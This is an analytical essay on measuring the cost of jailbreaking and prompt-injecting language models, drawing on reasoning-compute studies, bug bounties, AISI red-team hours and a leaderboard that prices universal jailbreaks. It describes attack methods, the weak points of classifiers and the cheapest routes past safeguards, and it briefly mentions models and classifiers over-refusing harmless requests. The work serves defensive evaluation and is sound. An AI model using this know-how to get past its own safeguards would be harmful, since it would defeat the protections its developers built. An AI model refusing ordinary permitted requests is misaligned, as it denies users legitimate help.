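Developers can also add compute when the model answers. Reasoning models write out steps before replying, and more steps take more compute. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of reasoning in two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks in the study.

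In some tests, the model had to solve a math problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. In others, it looked up a fact on a web page that contained malicious instructions. With the attacker's effort held fixed, the attack success rate usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases, a little more reasoning first helped the attacker, apparently because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's pattern.

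Zaremba and colleagues also let the attacker insert any numerical vectors in place of words, which is unrealistic. Longer reasoning still helped in nearly every task, but an attacker who used several of these vectors soon succeeded almost every time. The optimized vectors could grow to more than 1,000 times the normal length, which illustrates why latent adversarial training needs to limit the size of its changes.

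Forty human testers provided a more direct measure of the effort an attack takes. They attacked o1-preview at five reasoning levels, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. They then tried each prompt at the other levels.

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
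| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The average number of attempts doubled from level 1, the lowest, to level 5, the highest. With only 20 successes per level, each average could easily be off by a fifth, so the differences among the middle levels mean little. The doubling is more convincing, especially because reused prompts also worked less often. But the levels are settings rather than amounts of compute, so we can't use them to calculate a slope to compare with the one for adversarial training.

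Longer reasoning didn't help when the rules were unclear. At every reasoning level, an automated attacker that could freely rephrase a list of harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the scoring than to the model. The attacker often removed the harmful intent and asked for general information, which the policy allowed the model to give but the grader counted as a successful attack. The result still shows a limit of the method, since reasoning can only help a model apply rules that its developer has made clear.

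An attacker may also be able to stop the model from reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues tested a "Think Less" attack, which tries to shorten the model's reasoning, and found that o1-mini was considerably more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. A developer can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues tested the same idea on 12 open models, with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025). When the limit rose from 100 tokens to 16,000, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%. It also kept a secret in its instructions about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. Longer reasoning barely changed how often models refused plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% at every length.

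These gains depend on hiding the reasoning from the attacker. When Wu and colleagues counted any malicious text in the reasoning as a failure, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% to less than 20%. They explain this by treating each token of reasoning as another attempt at the attack. If every token has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the total chance is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A leaked secret does damage even if it appears only in the reasoning, but an attacker who wants an agent to send an email gains nothing if the agent only considers sending it. Even when the reasoning is hidden, an attack can take effect if the model uses external tools while it reasons, as some models do.

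More reasoning can help a model respond safely when it has to infer that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) spreads a harmful aim across several pieces of information. In tests without extra surrounding text, the share of safe responses rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium, but only to 92% at high.

Classifier safeguards may benefit less from extra compute. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every language model tested was worse at detecting attacks with reasoning switched on, although the reasoning budgets were small.

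Longer reasoning and adversarial training seem to work best together, because a model that misreads an attacked input can't reliably apply its rules to it, however long it reasons. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* gives the example of image attacks, whose success rate against a version of o1 fell only from 46% to 39% even at the highest compute level shown. In a separate experiment, adding an instruction to ignore text inside an image made an attack much harder on a model with extensive adversarial training, but gave no protection to a model without such training.

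### Attackers with stronger models

The results above on how much effort an attack takes assume particular attacking tools, but attackers can switch to better ones as new models appear. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They removed refusals from 22 open models so the models would act as attackers, then tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. Each attacker used methods modeled on human testers, including PAIR, and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

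They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. More capable models made better attackers, and more capable targets were usually harder to break. The difference between the two predicted success well. If $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ the target's, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

and the attack success rate $\rho$ follows

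$$\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=k\delta+b$$

For the typical target, $k$ was 1.73 and $b$ was −0.79, so an attacker as capable as its target would succeed on about 31% of requests. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human expert would score 89.8%. By their formula, the expert would succeed on about 64% of requests against a model that scores 80%, and about 11% against one that scores 95%.

The formula implies that a person of fixed ability becomes less effective at attacking chat models as the models improve. An existing chat model, however, becomes easier to attack whenever someone releases a stronger open model, because attackers can use the new model to achieve more with the same 25 attempts. If a developer measures the effort an attack takes only at release, that measurement will be too high a year later.

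Safety training can move a model away from this trend. Three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the Llama 2 models were too cautious, sometimes refusing harmless requests, while Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. The exceptions support the view that worst-case training protects models even against more capable attackers, though some of that protection may make them less useful.

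An exam score is also an imperfect measure of skill at attacking. Attack success correlated more closely with scores in social sciences, such as psychology, than with scores in technical subjects. Special training could make a model a much better attacker than its exam score suggests, and Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their formula might miss this.

OpenAI has since trained such an attacker with about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of its main models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) started from GPT-5.5 and trained it mainly to find prompt injections, rewarding it for breaking a varied group of defending models that were learning to resist it. In a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human testers or GPT-5.5 with the same tools. On ten data-theft tasks, it did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the easy ones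 and kept making progress on harder ones where GPT-5.5 stalled. Since GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, general ability alone can't explain the difference.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the new model in scenarios based on a public competition, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. Resistance also extended beyond the training examples. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also left software development out of its prompt-injection training. In these tests and others with unfamiliar data, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

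This is strong evidence that adversarial training with a capable attacker can protect a large chat model against attacks it has not seen. But the figure below 4% comes from the attacker that helped train the model. A harder test would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 and measure the compute it needs, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go. GPT-Red also had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, so these results are weaker evidence of protection against people seeking dangerous help from a chat model.

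## What have bug bounties and red-team hours shown about trained classifiers?

Attacking a model by hand mostly takes time, which compute figures leave out. For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, timed people attacking a classifier before and after its adversarial training. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the classifier had to block any continuation that introduced an injury.

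The classifier learned from its own failures in three rounds. First, contractors wrote injurious continuations that the classifier let through. Then another model paraphrased these, and finally contractors wrote more with a software tool that suggested edits. The baseline and the final version were each trained on 166,210 examples, and the only difference was that examples from the attacks replaced some of the ordinary ones in the final version's training set.

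The table gives the average number of minutes a contractor needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Contractor's method | Baseline classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |

Random testing would not have shown this improvement. Ziegler and colleagues ran both versions on 100,033 fresh continuations, 2,447 of which contained injuries, and each version missed two of those. Both blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations, so the extra protection didn't come from blocking more.

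The experiment comes close to testing whether training makes attacks harder or only displaces them. Contractors from the same pool attacked the classifier before and after training, and they could write whatever they liked. In a larger experiment with the tool, each contractor attacked a randomly assigned version each day without knowing which, and the time per failure again doubled. The attacks that succeeded against the final version worked nearly as well against the earlier ones, so most exploited old failures that training had missed, and few exploited new ones it had created.

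However, the doubling applies only to these contractors. When the researchers attacked the final classifier themselves with the same tool, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently. The tool also offset much of the attack time that training had added. A contractor who worked by hand against the baseline and then used the tool against the final version would have gone from 20 minutes per failure to 26.

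Having to spend twenty-six minutes on an attack is a small obstacle, and each successful attack produced a single story that nobody could reuse. Universal jailbreaks take longer to find and are worth more to the finder.

### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also filter another model's text, but they screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the model's answer. After every token, the second classifier estimated how likely the full answer was to be harmful, and it cut the answer off if the estimate got too high.

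As described earlier, the training goes from written rules to examples and invented attacks. The rules cover permitted topics as well as forbidden ones, because a classifier that has seen only forbidden chemistry tends to block ordinary chemistry too. The model that invents attacks works from descriptions of techniques Anthropic already knows about, so critics would expect attackers to switch to other kinds.

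Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers with jailbreak attempts built from techniques kept out of the training data, including some entirely new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of these attempts on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. No single technique got answers to all ten test questions. Performance on unfamiliar attacks improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more varied rewording. For the classifier that read requests, the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks also shrank as the model grew. Similarly, larger models in the experiments by Howe and colleagues were more robust to modest changes to an attack.

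These results show substantial transfer, but the attempts came from a fixed list. Anthropic paid people to try adaptive attacks.

### The first bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Anthropic ran its first one on these classifiers through HackerOne, a company that organizes such programs. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part over two months. They knew how the system was built, and they tried to get a guarded copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about weapons. Each report could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

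Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard that required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no single report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 for partial successes and survey responses.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that this took 4,720 hours of red-teaming (attacking a system with its developer's permission), with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If finds arrived at random at a constant rate $r$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours would be

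$$e^{-rT}$$

This falls to 5% when $rT$ is about 3, so zero finds in 4,720 hours would be surprising if the true rate were above about one per 1,600 hours. At the low end of the estimate, the limit would be about one per 1,100 hours.

But people learn as they go, so a constant rate describes them poorly. The average participant spent about 26 hours, and a hundred people may each give up before they would have succeeded.

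The system was also too strict for ordinary use, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's website. Even so, the participants' best results came mostly from exploiting the automatic grading, for example with long answers that earned points for their length. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a programming error that training on attack examples would not have fixed. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had detected harm.

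### The public demo

In February 2025, Anthropic opened another version to the public for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

Anthropic judged that one of the four winners had a universal jailbreak and that another was borderline. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the other two needed several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

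Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) reports that the four winners each spent at least 33 hours breaking this system, with an average of 50. But the participants as a group spent 3,700 hours, or about 925 hours for each person who cleared all eight questions and 3,700 for the one clear universal jailbreak. The 50-hour average is about right for attackers who already know they are good at this, while someone who hires people at random should expect a total closer to 925 hours.

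The demo winners' times also make the first bounty look less reassuring. Its participants averaged 26 hours, less than the fastest demo winner needed. The comparison is rough because the systems and questions differed, but many of the bounty participants may have stopped too soon.

Two features of the demo made attacks easier than they would be in practice. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, and they relied on it heavily, needing at least 40 rounds of feedback to answer the sixth question. Someone trying to make a weapon would instead have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could normally investigate users who keep triggering them and fix weaknesses as it learns of them.

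### Later bounties and retraining

Anthropic then moved to invitation-only bounties. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a program that offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers around Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program switched to Claude Opus 4 when that model came out in May 2025. Anthropic reported that the bounty and other tests had by then turned up several working jailbreaks, though most gave much worse answers than an unguarded model.

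Anthropic used attacks from the first bounty to test how well retraining works. It sorted about 16,000 of the participants' prompts by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on these. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two. False alarms also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5% of a set of harmless but advanced biology questions.

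A twentyfold drop on later attacks is good evidence that training on some attacks protects against others. It is weaker evidence about how much effort an attack now takes, because the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier and would have tried something else against the new one. Anthropic expects some future attacks to bypass this kind of repair entirely.

OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, and its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) repeated the offer for GPT-5. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the prize but cut the number of questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private program, with GPT-5.6 as its main target, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the announcement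 doesn't include the number of jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

Outsiders can infer little about attack cost from a reward without seeing the results. A claimed reward sets a rough upper limit, since somebody was willing to do the work for that sum, but an unclaimed one sets no lower limit, because the people who could have won it may not have applied. OpenAI may have doubled its reward because jailbreaks had become harder to find, or only because it wanted more testers.

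Anthropic extended its classifiers to cyberattacks in 2026 with its model Claude Fable 5. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic details Claude Fable 5 cybersecurity safeguards* reports that Amazon researchers bypassed them, and that Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use that method and opened a bounty for cyber jailbreaks. The 99% figure covers one known method and doesn't measure how hard it is to find another. A severity scale that Anthropic has drafted with partner companies may eventually help measure this. According to ThreatCluster, it grades how easily others could discover a jailbreak as well as how much the attacker gains from it.

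### Four systems compared

The most detailed results come from Cunningham and colleagues, who tested four successive systems in the same kind of bounty. The oldest has separate classifiers for requests and answers. The second replaces them with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its request. The third adds a smaller exchange classifier that screens everything and passes only suspicious conversations to the larger one. The newest screens first with a probe, a very simple detector that reads the guarded model's internal activity.

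An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability here if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak must get it to answer all eight.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two stages | Two stages with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
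| Attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per million attempts | 18.7 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Reported discovery time | 27 hours (average of the universal ones) | 100 hours (the universal one) | 33 hours (average of all five) | 30 hours (the only one) |
| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Compute, relative to the oldest system | 100% | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |

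The rate of vulnerabilities falls from left to right, and the newest system's rate is little more than a quarter of the oldest's. With so few finds, luck could account for much of this. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about

$$0.198\times 18.7\approx 3.7$$

finds on average. If finds are independent, the chance of seeing one or none is

$$e^{-3.7}(1+3.7)\approx 0.12$$

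So if the oldest system's rate were known exactly, a system no better than it would have done this well about 12% of the time. Allowing for the uncertainty in that rate, which is based on 13 finds, raises the chance to about 15%.

The evidence for the redesign as a whole is better. The three newer systems all read requests and answers together. Their combined total was 8 finds in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a split at least this favorable to the newer systems about 4.5% of the time.

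The bounties also differed in ways that this calculation leaves out. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. Someone with an attack that worked on six questions therefore had less reason to report it. It is also doubtful that the discoveries were independent, since a person who has found one attack is well placed to find a second.

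The four discovery times don't increase steadily. Some cover only universal jailbreaks, while others cover every high-risk vulnerability. Two of them describe a single find, and participants estimated the times themselves.

Participants found no universal jailbreak in the newest system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but this is weak evidence of its robustness. The February 2025 demo produced one clear universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,736 hours of testing would find none about 63% of the time.

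The defense has clearly become more efficient. The newest system uses about a twenty-ninth of the oldest one's compute and refuses less ordinary traffic, with no sign of being easier to break. This saving is in the compute for running the safeguard, which a developer pays for on every message, whereas Howe and colleagues measured the compute needed to train a more robust model.

Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. They don't say how many hours it took. The table's zero for that system covers only the bounty, whose participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts.

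### Displacement or a higher price?

Anthropic redesigned its classifiers because further testing showed they were vulnerable to reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation attacks. A critic could reasonably call this displacement, because the first classifiers learned from known attack styles and attackers moved to styles the classifiers handled badly.

The failures did move, but this was more than displacement because the easiest remaining attack took more effort than before. When Anthropic set its safety standard, universal jailbreaks for most models were public and almost anyone could use them. Successful participants, who had been selected for their skill, reported taking an average of 27 hours to get past the older classifiers. Even if that figure is off by a factor of two or three, going from a web search to several days of skilled work is a large increase. The attacks also tended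 to make the model less capable.

The evidence for a further increase after the redesign is weaker. The rate of finds fell by about half, but the average time per find hardly changed, excluding the single 100-hour case. This may be because fewer people could break the newer systems, but those who could took about as long as before.

It is unclear how much of this supports worst-case training. Cunningham and colleagues built the exchange classifier by giving the existing request classifier the answers as well as the requests, with no special training. The drop from 18.7 finds per million attempts to 8.9 therefore came from the added text, and perhaps from using a larger model to check the answers. When training against known attacks stops helping, a developer may do better by changing what information the safeguard receives.

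### Expert hours at the AI Security Institute

AISI's testers do this work full time, so their hours are easier to interpret than a bounty's. In their best-known comparison, of two systems released six months apart, breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes on one and more than seven hours on the other. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Xander Davies says that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for requests in a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He also says that across recent models from different companies, the time for the same kind of request ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

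The gap between categories matters less than a gap between attack families would, even though it looks like displacement. An attacker who wants help with a pathogen can switch jailbreak techniques and still get it, but help with fraud is no use to them. The 10-minute figure means that most other kinds of misuse had little protection. That doesn't make help with biology easier to get unless the attacker can disguise a biology question as something else.

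A gap between companies is a more serious problem, because an attacker can often take the same question to a less protected model.

AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its defenses. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, models' scores on a difficult science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were usually harder to break, but they tested models without separate classifiers. General ability seems to matter much less once some companies add strong safeguards and others don't.

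The figures for 2026 mostly concern cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about, and AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

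Six hours is far more than 10 minutes, so cyber safeguards may have caught up with biological ones, though Davies doesn't say which harms his 10-minute figure covered. But six hours is no more than the seven AISI had needed for biology the year before, so these records don't show that the time needed for a jailbreak multiplies by 40 every six months, as extending the first comparison would imply.

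Part of the reason may be that the testers keep improving. Davies says his team has responded to each advance in defense with more sophisticated attacks, and in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated attack on the best-defended systems. If a defense gets twice as strong while its testers get twice as good, the recorded hours stay the same, so comparing hours from different years understates progress in defense. The hours still measure how long a skilled attacker with up-to-date methods needs, which is what a developer needs to know. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric".

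### What an hour measures

Participants' skill affects these figures more than anything else. In the February demo, 339 participants got past the first question and four got past all eight. With such a group, the average hours per success depends mostly on how many beginners take part, so Anthropic could have doubled it just by attracting more of them. The hours spent by the best participants are better evidence about dangerous attackers, but they come from very few people.

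Pay affects who takes part and for how long. Anthropic calculates that its top reward of $26,000 would come to $520 an hour for a skilled person who succeeds in 50 hours. Averaged over all participants' estimated hours, the first bounty paid about $20 an hour and the demo about $15. At those rates, an expert who doubts that a system can be broken has little reason to spend a week on it, and the system looks stronger when such experts stay away. Anthropic announced cash prizes two days into the demo, and the first full success came later that week, but the results don't show that the prizes led to it.

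The number of hours is an estimate. For the first bounty, Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into blocks of time, counted the blocks in which each person was active, and adjusted the totals to match what participants reported in a survey. They paid $50 per response and told people that the payment didn't depend on the hours they reported. They warn that the total may still be too high because it relies on self-reports. Logs also don't capture the time people spend thinking or practicing on other models.

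Any figure for red-teaming hours should be reported with the classifier's refusal rate, because a stricter classifier takes longer to break. The first bounty tested a classifier that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so its 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak can't be compared directly with results for systems that refuse less than 0.1%. Companies also trade extra refusals for protection in practice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes launching the model with a very broad classifier to avoid delaying its release, and later rewriting the rules to let more harmless biology through.

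### A filter is not the model

All of these results concern a filter separate from the model. The filter only has to recognize forbidden content in a few subjects, and it can be trained for that without making the model worse at anything else. A model that learns to refuse also has to stay useful on every other request.

Sharma and colleagues compared safety training and classifiers on a random tenth of the prompts from the first bounty. A model without any safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Ordinary safety training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding the request classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the answer classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many participants had toned down their questions to get past the classifiers, so the prompts are not a fair test of the model's own refusals. The comparison still suggests that nearly all the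 protection in these bounties came from the classifiers.

Keeping the classifiers separate from the model also means that an attacker has to defeat both. In 2026, Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have broken Fable 5, arguing that getting past the model's refusals leaves the classifiers running, SecurityWeek reports. This advantage disappears when developers publish a model's weights because, as AISI points out, anyone running the model can switch the classifiers off.

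The bounties also can't isolate the effect of the attack examples in a classifier's training, because no published bounty tested two copies of the same classifier, one trained with those examples and one without. Results on fixed sets of prompts suggest that the examples help a good deal, and Anthropic's retraining experiment also suggests that they help. Of the tests above that measured human time, only the one by Ziegler and colleagues compared a classifier before and after such training, and it used a small classifier for detecting injuries in fan fiction.

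## Does the price hold when attacks are automated, reused or sent to a weaker model?

Software can now do much of the searching that took bounty participants dozens of hours. Once someone finds a jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the search. An attacker who can't break one company's model can also take the same request to another company's. All of this reduces the effort an attacker needs, even if the guarded model is no easier to break.

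### Four models, one set of attacks

For FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on four leading models in July 2026. They started with 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million distinct attacks. They drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand, favoring techniques that tend to work.

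The attacks had to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks). Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so each attack was first tried on eight requests per domain, then on another 24 if it succeeded on at least half of those. Attacks that again succeeded on at least half were tried on all 72, and those that worked on more than 75% of these counted as universal jailbreaks.

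| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two models that broke. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. Both kinds of attack worked best in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new ones. Someone with that much experience would probably pay far less than $58.

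### How a search becomes a price

The $58 and $278 figures are the total spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues see two problems with this average. A real attacker may need only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. The average also treats ten jailbreaks that repeat one idea the same as ten unrelated ones, although the ten that repeat one idea are harder to find by chance.

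Their second estimate follows a thrifty attacker who takes candidate attacks in random order, tries each on eight requests, and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker tests the survivors on 103 requests, enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% fairly reliably, and stops at the first universal jailbreak. The expected cost is

$$\text{cost}=c\,\big[8+s\,(103-8)\big]\times\frac{V}{W}\times R$$

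$c$ is the average price of one attempt and $s$ is the average chance that a candidate passes the first test, so the bracket gives the average number of attempts per candidate. $V$ is the number of candidates and $W$ is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker tries about $V/W$ candidates for each one that passes both. $R$ is 1 if the working attacks are all distinct and larger if many are near-copies.

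| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Above $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Above $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

These prices depend on the attacker's methods as well as the model. An attacker who skipped the first test and gave every candidate the full 103 requests would pay $719 instead of $102 for chemistry on Grok 4.5, and about $3,300 instead of $307 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two ways of estimating costs also give different results. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24 per jailbreak found, about a ninth of the $206 in the table. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings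 of their second estimate, the dollar amounts changed considerably but the order of the models never did, so the ranking is more reliable than any single price.

The $14,200 floor uses the same reasoning as the estimate for Anthropic's first bounty, in which participants found no universal jailbreak. After 1,000 failures, up to about three attacks in 1,000 might still work, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 candidates. The floor is the same for every model where the search found nothing, so we can't use it to tell whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool as the 1,000 that failed.

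The lack of universal jailbreaks for biology in the table is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 answers, the judge missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate must be lower for some attacks, since ten attacks on an earlier Grok model passed the threshold in biology.

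### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

Timm and colleagues had tested that earlier model, Grok 4.3, two weeks before Grok 4.5, so comparing the two gives a rough test of displacement. The expert-built attacks produced the ten biological jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 but none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more of them overall.

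In biology, the drop looks like real protection. If the failures had moved to other attacks in the pool, some of those attacks would still have worked on Grok 4.5. The same judge scored both versions, so its errors probably don't explain the drop. However, the attacks in the pool share many techniques, so one fix may have stopped all ten, and an attack outside the pool may work with just as little effort.

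The protection didn't extend to the other domains. This doesn't matter to an attacker set on a particular pathogen, but one who wants to kill many people by any means can switch to chemical weapons for about $102. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of worst-case training, because it is between two finished products and their developer may have changed the filters, the training or both.

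All four of the July models now have successors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that specializes in attacking AI systems, measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, the chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries for an even chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and about 49 against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures don't measure universal jailbreaks, so they can't be used to update the dollar prices, but they suggest that safeguards still differ considerably between companies.

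### Attacks that adapt

The leaderboard's most important limit is that every attack was fixed in advance, so its floor describes an attacker who doesn't adapt to refusals. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust to the target's responses because running them for thousands of attacks and hundreds of requests would have cost too much. They note that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

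An adaptive attacker may pay much less than the leaderboard's floor of $14,200. The automated search that AISI introduced in February 2026 broke one deployed classifier system for $330, using 660,000 queries, and another for $210, using 800,000. Both systems predate Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be harder to break. Still, each attack cost less than a fortieth of the floor, so a developer shouldn't treat $14,200 as the least a capable attacker would have to spend.

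In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to beat 12 published academic defenses, three of which train models on attack examples. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The researchers assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power and deliberately didn't study how hard each defense was to break. Their results therefore refute claims that these defenses prevent attacks, but don't show how much each defense raised the cost of an attack.

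### Costs missing from the bill

The price of an automated search includes computing but not the risk of getting caught. An attacker who sends 660,000 messages to a closed model, many of them blocked, is easy to notice. The developer can ban the account, forcing the attacker to open another.

Suppose that a search needs $q$ queries at a price of $c$ each, that the safeguard flags a fraction $f$ of them, that the developer bans an account after $b$ flags, and that a new account costs the attacker $a$. The full price is then

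$$P=qc+\frac{qf}{b}\,a$$

The search that used 660,000 queries cost $330. The same search on the same classifier would cost more if the developer banned accounts, and how much more would depend on the number of flags allowed before a ban. In an invented example, the safeguard flags half the queries and each new account costs $5. If the developer bans accounts after 100 flags, the attacker needs 3,300 accounts, which adds $16,500 and brings the total to about $16,800. If the developer waits for 10,000 flags, the attacker needs only 33 accounts, which adds $165 and brings the total to about $500.

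The formula still leaves out the chance that investigators link the accounts to a person, which may deter people more than any fee. It also assumes that the developer checks for repeated flags. Anthropic lists access controls, offline monitoring, classifiers and the model's own training among Fable 5's safeguards. A test of the classifiers alone would miss what the other safeguards add to an attacker's costs.

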